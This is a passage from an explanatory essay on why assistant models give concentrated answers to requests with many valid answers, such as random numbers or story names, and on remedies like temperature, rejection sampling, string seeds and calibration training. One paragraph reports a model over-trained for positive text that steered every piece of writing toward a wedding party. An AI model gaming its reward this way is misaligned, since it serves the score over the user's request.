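Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, raised a simpler problem with training on example answers. Someone paid to write an example answer to "give me a random number between 1 and 10" can pick any number in that range, but the model learns to produce the one the writer picked. Karpathy added that the same thing happens, less visibly, with every prompt that has more than one good answer.

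Supervised training uses the same loss as training on text, $-\log p$, so it still rewards matching frequencies, but the frequencies in the examples are wrong. If a prompt asking for a random number appears once, with the answer 7, the loss is lowest when the model gives 7 a probability of 1. If 100 people each answered the same prompt after rolling a ten-sided die, the loss would be lowest near 10% for each number. If they chose numbers themselves, without a die, the model would learn the human preference for 7.

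Unlike sharpening, this can create a favourite that the base model lacked, because the example can be any number. Training data also often contain answers written by other models, or only the answers that raters scored highest, as with text-davinci-002. Both kinds of example can be less varied than answers written by many different people.

Stories provide the most direct evidence. According to *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026), Hamilton and Mimno traced the recurrence of Elias and his lighthouse in model-written stories to 3,053 stories in one open model's post-training data. Text frequency alone could not explain the pattern, because both words are rare in novels and web text. However, the tracing covers only one model, and the models in their study had different favourite names.

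If labelling is the cause, better data should avoid the problem, and some evidence supports this. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) reports that fine-tuned models' answers can be either too concentrated or more varied than the target, depending on the model and the data. Supervised training therefore does not always narrow a model's answers, which may be why studies disagree about whether it or preference training causes most of the narrowing.

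The labelling argument is less convincing for prompts that are unlike any of the examples. A few requests for random numbers could teach a model to say 7, but they may not teach it to inspect server C. For the argument to explain that choice, some broader habit would have to carry over from one kind of prompt to another.

Readers of janus's post suggested that the habit could be answering as one particular writer. A base model predicts text that could be by anyone, which is partly why its answers vary. Suppose ten equally likely writers each have a different favourite number. The base model spreads its answers over all ten numbers, but after training has settled on one writer, only that writer's favourite remains. This would also explain why text-davinci-002 gave a flatter distribution in an imitation Python session, where the assistant is not the one choosing. However, the idea does not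 predict which number the assistant will favour.

### When one best answer is the aim

Christiano questioned whether concentration is usually a fault. If a user asks whether something is true and the model considers it 80% likely, the intended reply is always "Probably". Replying "Yes" in 80% of conversations and "No" in the rest would be worse. He noted that people who use base models usually lower the temperature anyway to get more sensible replies.

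On this view, developers deliberately train a model to give its best answer, and its favoured random numbers are a side effect. Christiano guessed that much of fine-tuning is learning to give the answers the model would have given at temperature 0, since those are the most likely to be right. This tendency could then extend to prompts that no rater saw, just as multiplying all the logits by the same number would affect every prompt. Such training would explain sharpening without assuming a preference for familiar text but, like that preference, it cannot change which answer is most likely.

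This explains why developers might accept some loss of variety, but neither this argument nor the similar one from Wagner and Abend justifies a model favouring one side when asked to flip a coin. Christiano himself accepted that concentration is sometimes undesirable, and thought OpenAI should offer both kinds of model.

### What remains unexplained about wording

These theories concern the distribution of answers to one prompt. They have less to offer on why two wordings of the same request get different answers, though the formulas do allow a prediction. For answers $a$ and $b$, let $D_0$ be the difference in the base model's log odds between two wordings, and $D^*$ the same difference after training. Then

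$$D^* = \gamma D_0 + \frac{\Delta r_1 - \Delta r_2}{\beta}$$

where $\Delta r_1$ and $\Delta r_2$ are the advantages in true reward of $a$ over $b$ under each wording. If the rewards are the same for both wordings and there is no typicality bias, $\gamma$ is 1 and training leaves the wording effect unchanged in log odds. Typicality multiplies it. A reward model that is itself sensitive to wording adds to or subtracts from it. If $a$'s advantage is 0.05 larger under one wording and $\beta$ is 0.1, the log odds shift by 0.5.

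One could find out which case applies by measuring the log odds of the same two answers in a base model and its assistant over many paraphrases. But the equation does not explain $D_0$. A base model might respond to a change of verb because "flip" and "toss" appear in different kinds of text. A trailing space has a much less obvious connection to the answer.

The reward also affects how much the prompt influences the outcome. janus reports that Christiano saw an OpenAI model, trained too hard to produce positive text, steer whatever it was writing towards a wedding party. Christiano attributed this to the reward depending only on the text produced, which made the same ending best for every prompt. A reward for following instructions also depends on the prompt, so the favoured answer can differ between requests. Such a reward does not make the model treat two paraphrases alike, because each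 reply is scored against its own prompt.

The effect of irrelevant words is even harder to explain. An association in text could link koalas to eucalyptus, and shared output dimensions may help link a few numbers to animals, but neither explains why a model applies the association to someone else's favourite food. For most harmless rewordings, no theory predicts even which answer will become more likely, so researchers have to run both prompts to find out.

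## Trials of remedies

Trying to spread out a model's answers can also show why they were concentrated. For instance, if changing the prompt brings back alternative answers, post-training cannot have erased what the model knew about them.

### Raising the temperature

Temperature is the easiest setting to change, but GPT-4o would need one far above the limit of 2 in OpenAI's interface to produce a 70/30 split. For a gap of $g$ between the two logits, the required temperature is

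$$T = \frac{g}{\ln(0.7/0.3)} = \frac{14}{0.847} \approx 16.5$$

with the gap of about 14 that Jang and colleagues measured. At a temperature of 2, the odds are still $e^7$, and the less likely answer would appear about once in 1,100 replies.

A higher temperature limit would not help much, because raising the temperature also makes every irrelevant token more likely. Suppose 100,000 other tokens have logits 30 below that of the most likely token. At a temperature of 16.5, each would be about 16% as likely as the top token, and fewer than one reply in 10,000 would begin with either permitted answer.

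An operator could block the irrelevant tokens, but would then need a different temperature for each prompt, since GPT-4o's gaps ranged from 3.75 to over 16. No finite temperature is high enough to produce an even split, because the formula then divides by $\ln 1$, which is zero. Temperature can only shrink the gaps, whereas the "N/A" correction adjusts each answer separately.

### Describing instead of drawing

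Jang and colleagues tried ten prompts on GPT-4o with five target distributions, making 200 calls for each target. Eight of the prompts asked for one draw per call. With the plain version, the average total variation distance from the target was 0.52, close to the 0.54 of a model that always gives the most likely option. Telling the model about its bias left the distance at 0.52, and showing it example draws reduced it only to 0.50. Step-by-step reasoning did best, at 0.43.

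Giving GPT-4o a sampling algorithm to follow produced an error of 0.48. The algorithm starts from a random number, and GPT-4o picked that number as unevenly as it picked its other answers.

The other two prompts asked for a description of the distribution, either as a list of examples or as a set of probabilities. Both had an error of 0.03, but the target distributions were stated, so the model may have done little more than repeat them. The survey test is better evidence that the model has more information than its single answers show, because it had to estimate the shares itself and the error still halved.

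Verbalized Sampling, which Zhang and colleagues proposed along with their theory of typicality bias, applies the same idea to open-ended requests. VentureBeat gives the instruction as "Generate 5 responses with their corresponding probabilities, sampled from the full distribution." *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes a further step, drawing one answer from the list according to the stated probabilities. If a program makes this draw and the model gives one joke 35% and another 25%, users will see them in those proportions.

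Zhang and colleagues report that the method produced creative writing 1.6 to 2.1 times as diverse as direct requests did, without reducing factual accuracy or safety. This supports their view that post-training changes which answer a model gives when asked for one, but that the model can still produce the alternatives.

The stated probabilities may contribute little to the gain from Verbalized Sampling. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) compared the method with asking for all the answers in one reply. When GPT-4o could give up to 50 answers to simple questions, a plain list covered 89.8% of the possible answers and a list with probabilities covered 84.3%. For an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, the figures were 88.6% and 89.8%. However, coverage does not measure whether the probabilities are accurate, and a user who wants common answers to stay common would need accurate probabilities.

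### Accepting or rejecting a proposed answer

In *Flipping Against All Odds* (2025), Xiao, Zenn and colleagues adapted rejection sampling, a standard statistical method, by having a program propose an answer and a language model accept or reject it.

To simulate a coin that gives 1 with probability 0.75, the program flips a fair coin and puts the result in a prompt that describes both coins. The model should always accept a 1 and should accept a 0 a third of the time. If it rejects the result, the program flips again. On average, six flips give three 1s, all of which are accepted, and three 0s, one of which is accepted, so 75% of the accepted results are 1s.

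In general, if the target gives outcome $x$ probability $P(x)$ and the proposals give it $Q(x)$, the model should accept $x$ with probability

$$A(x) = \frac{P(x)}{M\,Q(x)}$$

where $M$ is the largest value of $P(x)/Q(x)$, which keeps every acceptance probability at or below 1. In the example, $M$ is 1.5.

Xiao and colleagues tested four models on 101 coins, with probabilities from 0 to 1, and collected 100 answers for each coin. Llama 3.1 70B had an average error of 0.20 when asked directly and 0.06 with rejection sampling. Even a perfect sampler would have an error of about 0.03 by chance. Rejection sampling usually cut the error by more than half on the other three models too.

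Rejection sampling also reduced the effect of wording. When Llama answered directly, its error was 0.25 if the prompt stated only the probability of a 1 and 0.12 if it stated both probabilities. With rejection sampling, the errors for all four wordings were between 0.05 and 0.08.

This success is puzzling, because accepting a 0 a third of the time itself requires a weighted coin flip. In one printed reply, Llama correctly calculated the probability as one third, wrote that it had no random-number generator, and rejected the 0 because one third is less than a half.

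The improvement comes largely from the program's coin, which supplies randomness the model lacks. A completely deterministic model that accepted a proposal whenever the acceptance probability was at least a half would average an error of 0.14 over all the coins, compared with 0.25 if it answered directly and always gave the more likely side. For a fair coin, it would accept every proposal and pass on the program's flips unchanged. Llama's error of 0.06 is lower than 0.14, so its own decisions must have varied to some useful extent.

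Errors in those decisions also distort the result less than errors in a direct answer. If the model accepts 0s 43% of the time instead of 33%, the share of 1s falls from 75% to 70%, so a ten-point error in the acceptance rate changes the result by five points.

Xiao and colleagues tested how much the prompt's wording contributed by removing the program's coin and always proposing a 1. Llama's error was then 0.12. The wording seemed to help partly because it led the model to miscalculate the acceptance probability. When they told the model to use the correct formula, the error rose to 0.18, close to that of direct requests. With the program's coin restored, the error with the correct formula was 0.07.

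The gains were smaller on harder tasks. Rejection sampling cut the error by about 60% for one coin flip, but by only a third when the model had to produce the number of heads in five flips.

### Computing an answer from a random string

In *String Seed of Thought*, Misaki and Akiba (2025) prompt the model to supply its own randomness by writing a random string and calculating its choice from it. Models often do this by adding up the numerical codes of the characters and taking a remainder. For the string "k7Q", the codes are 107, 55 and 81, which add up to 243. Dividing by 10 leaves a remainder of 3. To give heads a probability of 30%, remainders from 0 to 2 can mean heads and the rest tails, so this string gives tails.

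The characters need not be evenly distributed for this to work. Suppose a model chooses characters with odd codes 70% of the time, and a fair coin depends on whether the total is odd. With $n$ independent characters, the probability of an odd total differs from 50% by

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,(0.4)^n$$

which is 20 percentage points for one character but only half a point for five. Adding many slightly biased choices almost cancels the bias.

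The table shows the Jensen–Shannon divergence for two uneven targets, multiplied by 1,000 and averaged over ten sets of 100 answers. The divergence is zero for identical distributions, and a model that always gave the likelier side of the 30/70 coin would score 117.

| Model | 30/70 coin, direct | 30/70 coin, string | Nine options, direct | Nine options, string |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 117.3 | 9.6 | 290.3 | 34.2 |
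| DeepSeek-V3 | 111.5 | 3.5 | 297.3 | 44.9 |
| o4-mini | 86.1 | 13.1 | 61.6 | 18.7 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 69.6 | 1.5 | 138.2 | 18.1 |
| QwQ-32B | 109.5 | 2.5 | 260.6 | 11.5 |
| Random-number generator | 1.9 | – | 13.7 | – |

GPT-4o improved greatly here, although it failed when Jang and colleagues gave it a sampling algorithm. The results probably differ because a single number comes from one very lopsided choice, while a string combines many.

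In a wider test on DeepSeek-R1, with two to 64 options, Misaki and Akiba compared strings against higher temperatures, example draws, and 50 paraphrases combined with shuffled options. The paraphrases with shuffling came closest to the strings when every option should have been equally likely, but did much worse when one option should have been more common. Shuffling can average out a preference for a position, but it gives the model no way to produce an uneven split such as 70/30.

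The string method also works on open-ended requests. On NoveltyBench, a test of variety, DeepSeek-R1 gave an average of 6.2 different answers in eight replies with it, compared with 4.7 when the prompt only asked for diversity. Paraphrasing the prompt and raising the temperature to 1.0 each gave 5.6. The string method also raised a score that reflects quality as well as variety from 5.2 to 5.9, about the same as the higher temperature's 6.0.

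Misaki and Akiba note that models with fewer than about 8 billion parameters often can't carry out the calculation. A model can also take a shortcut, such as using only the first character, which brings back whatever bias that character has.

### Comparing two strings

More recent models also write their random strings unevenly. Guo, Lv and colleagues (2026), in *Mutual Debiasing via Dual-Seed Comparison for Probabilistic Sampling in Large Language Models*, collected 1,000 strings of 16 characters from each of six models, and none of the models used the 95 available characters evenly. Gemini 3.1 Pro used 94 of them, Claude Opus 4.6 used 68 and Kimi K2.5 used 29.

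Repeated strings are a bigger problem than uneven character frequencies, because adding up the characters can cancel the unevenness. Qwen3.5-27B often began its strings with "K7mP9xQ2". If a model writes an identical string in 30% of calls, any fixed calculation will give the same answer in all of them.

Guo and colleagues propose having the model write two strings, shuffle each one and compare them character by character. The model writes 1 where the first string's character has the higher character code and 0 elsewhere. For "m4Kd" and "B9aP", this gives 1001, which is binary for 9. Dividing by 16, the number of possible four-digit binary results, gives 0.5625. The model uses this number to draw from the target distribution. The experiments used 16-character strings, which allow 65,536 different values.

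If both characters in a comparison come independently from the same distribution, either is equally likely to be higher, however uneven that distribution is. Ties count as 0, so the probability of a 1 is

$$\Pr(1) = \frac{1-\gamma}{2}, \qquad \gamma = \sum_a p_a^2$$

where $p_a$ is the probability of character $a$ and $\gamma$ is the probability of a tie. A model that used only 20 characters, all equally often, would produce a 1 in 47.5% of comparisons.

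The main weakness is that the two strings may not be independent, because the model can see the first while it writes the second. The tests measured the largest gap in cumulative shares, as in the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test. When a program recalculated the comparisons, Claude Opus 4.6's gap on uniform numbers was 0.34 before shuffling and 0.14 after. Using strings from an ordinary random-number generator reduced it to 0.06.

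Across five models and five continuous distributions, using two strings gave a smaller gap than using one string or a direct request in 24 of 25 cases. The comparison somewhat favours the two-string method, because the single-string prompt was designed for choices from a list. The average gap was below 0.096, the 5% threshold for 200 numbers, in only 12 of the 25 cases.

A model can produce a good distribution without following the procedure correctly. MiniMax-M2.5 made all the comparisons correctly in only 6% to 24% of its replies, but its mistakes usually changed the overall distribution very little. The written steps often contain errors, so they are an unreliable check on an individual draw.

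The approach did well on a practical task, writing medical exam questions. Qwen3.5-9B put 64% of the right answers at C when asked directly and 38% with one string. With a version of the two-string method, each letter got between 24% and 26% of the right answers.

### Random words in the prompt

A program can also vary a model's answers by adding irrelevant text to the prompt. In *Addressing LLM Diversity by Infusing Random Concepts* (2026), Agrawal and Goyal asked four models to name ten items in a category, such as Hollywood actors, and put random words or a random sentence before the request. They ran each of 100 requests 100 times.

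The gains were statistically significant but mostly small. For requests that did not ask for the best-known items, a random word raised the median number of different answers from 18 to 35 for Gemma 3 4B, from 21 to 26 for Mistral Large and from 16 to 18 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Gemma's gain consisted largely of rare answers, so its entropy rose only from 3.85 to 4.16 bits, equivalent to going from about 14 equally common names to 18. A model that gave the same ten names every time would score 10 on this scale.

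Adding ten words worked no better than adding one. Agrawal and Goyal also report that meaningless strings worked as well as words, which would suggest that the effect did not depend on the words' meanings. But the four figures printed for strings are identical to those for words, so one set may have been copied by mistake.

Random words, like the varied prompts used in simulated surveys, can spread answers out but cannot be used to target a particular distribution. The study did not measure whether the additional answers were correct.

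### Training models to sample

If assistants repeat themselves because their training examples gave only one answer to questions with many acceptable answers, better examples should reduce the repetition. Baldelli, Kuriakose and colleagues (*Probabilistic Calibration Is a Trainable Capability in Language Models*, 2026) tested this on 12 open models with 0.6 to 27 billion parameters. They trained each model on requests for a single number from a named distribution, such as a bell curve with a given mean and spread.

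One version of the training used ordinary example answers, which a program drew at random from the right distribution and redrew each time a prompt recurred.

The other version gave the model the correct probability of every next token. Suppose the target is an even spread over the whole numbers from 1 to 12, and each digit is one token. Four of the 12 numbers begin with 1, so the first token should be "1" with a probability of 4/12. After "1", there should be a 1/4 probability each of stopping, writing 0, writing 1 and writing 2. Training then reduced the difference between the model's probabilities and these targets.

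Both versions worked, and their results were statistically indistinguishable after the same number of training steps. On 12 kinds of distribution that the models had not seen in training, the error typically fell to between a quarter and a half of its original size. When the request was phrased in four other ways, a trained model's worst result was still better than the original model's best.

The result fits the idea that unvaried examples caused the original concentration but does not prove it, because a remedy can work without reversing the cause.

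Baldelli and colleagues also tried string seeds and other temperatures on the untrained models. Neither worked as well as the training. String seeds were unreliable, but seven of the 12 models were smaller than the size below which Misaki and Akiba warn that string seeds may fail.

The training also affected answers to other requests. The table shows results for five models before and after training on next-token probabilities. The first pair of columns gives the share of distinct answers among 100 responses to the same request, such as one for a random city. The NoveltyBench score reflects both variety and quality, and the general score combines five short tests of knowledge and reasoning.

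| Model | Different answers, before | After | NoveltyBench, before | After | General score, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 57% | 45% | 2.64 | 1.65 | 0.36 | 0.30 |
| Qwen3-14B | 11% | 49% | 3.39 | 4.10 | 0.68 | 0.72 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 6% | 40% | 2.27 | 2.86 | 0.72 | 0.68 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 36% | 19% | 3.39 | 3.13 | 0.48 | 0.46 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 36% | 73% | 3.79 | 2.18 | 0.46 | 0.33 |

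Answers became more varied in eight of the 12 models. GPT-OSS-20B gave twice as many different answers, but its NoveltyBench score fell sharply, so variety alone is a poor goal. The general tests contain only 500 questions in total, so score differences of a few hundredths could be due to chance.

Performance on school mathematics fell most consistently. Baldelli and colleagues suggest that training on bare numbers, with reasoning turned off, teaches models to answer too briefly. Adding worked problems to the training could test this.

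Training of this kind may also help when done before reinforcement learning, which learns little if a model keeps finding the same solution. *PRISM* (2026) reports that teaching a model to vary its answers through a controllable sampling interface preserved diversity during later reinforcement learning on mathematics and code.

### External random numbers

When the outcomes and their probabilities are known, an ordinary random-number generator is more accurate than any of these methods and uses less computation, as Baldelli and colleagues acknowledge. A program can make the draw and put the result in the prompt, for example as an instruction to write a question whose right answer is C. This also avoids relying on code tools that start every session from the same seed.

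Xiao and colleagues argue that a random number generator is not always available. A model acting as an agent may have to break a tie without running code, or its operator may forbid code for security reasons. These limits also apply to rejection sampling, which needs a program to propose answers and repeat the calls. Any program that can do this could draw the final answer itself. String methods are more useful in such cases because they need only one reply and no tools.

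Guo and colleagues warn against using their method for passwords, encryption keys or decisions with money at stake, because an adversary who knows the prompt may be able to guess the strings it uses.

A random generator is also not enough when nobody can list the outcomes in advance, as with stories. It can choose from a list the model has written, but not anything the model left out. It can instead supply a random string for the model to build an answer from. Misaki and Akiba found that this helped DeepSeek-R1 choose among fixed options, but when the target probabilities were unequal, the model did better with strings it had written itself, though these were less random. They suggest this is because a model writes strings that are easier for it to calculate with.
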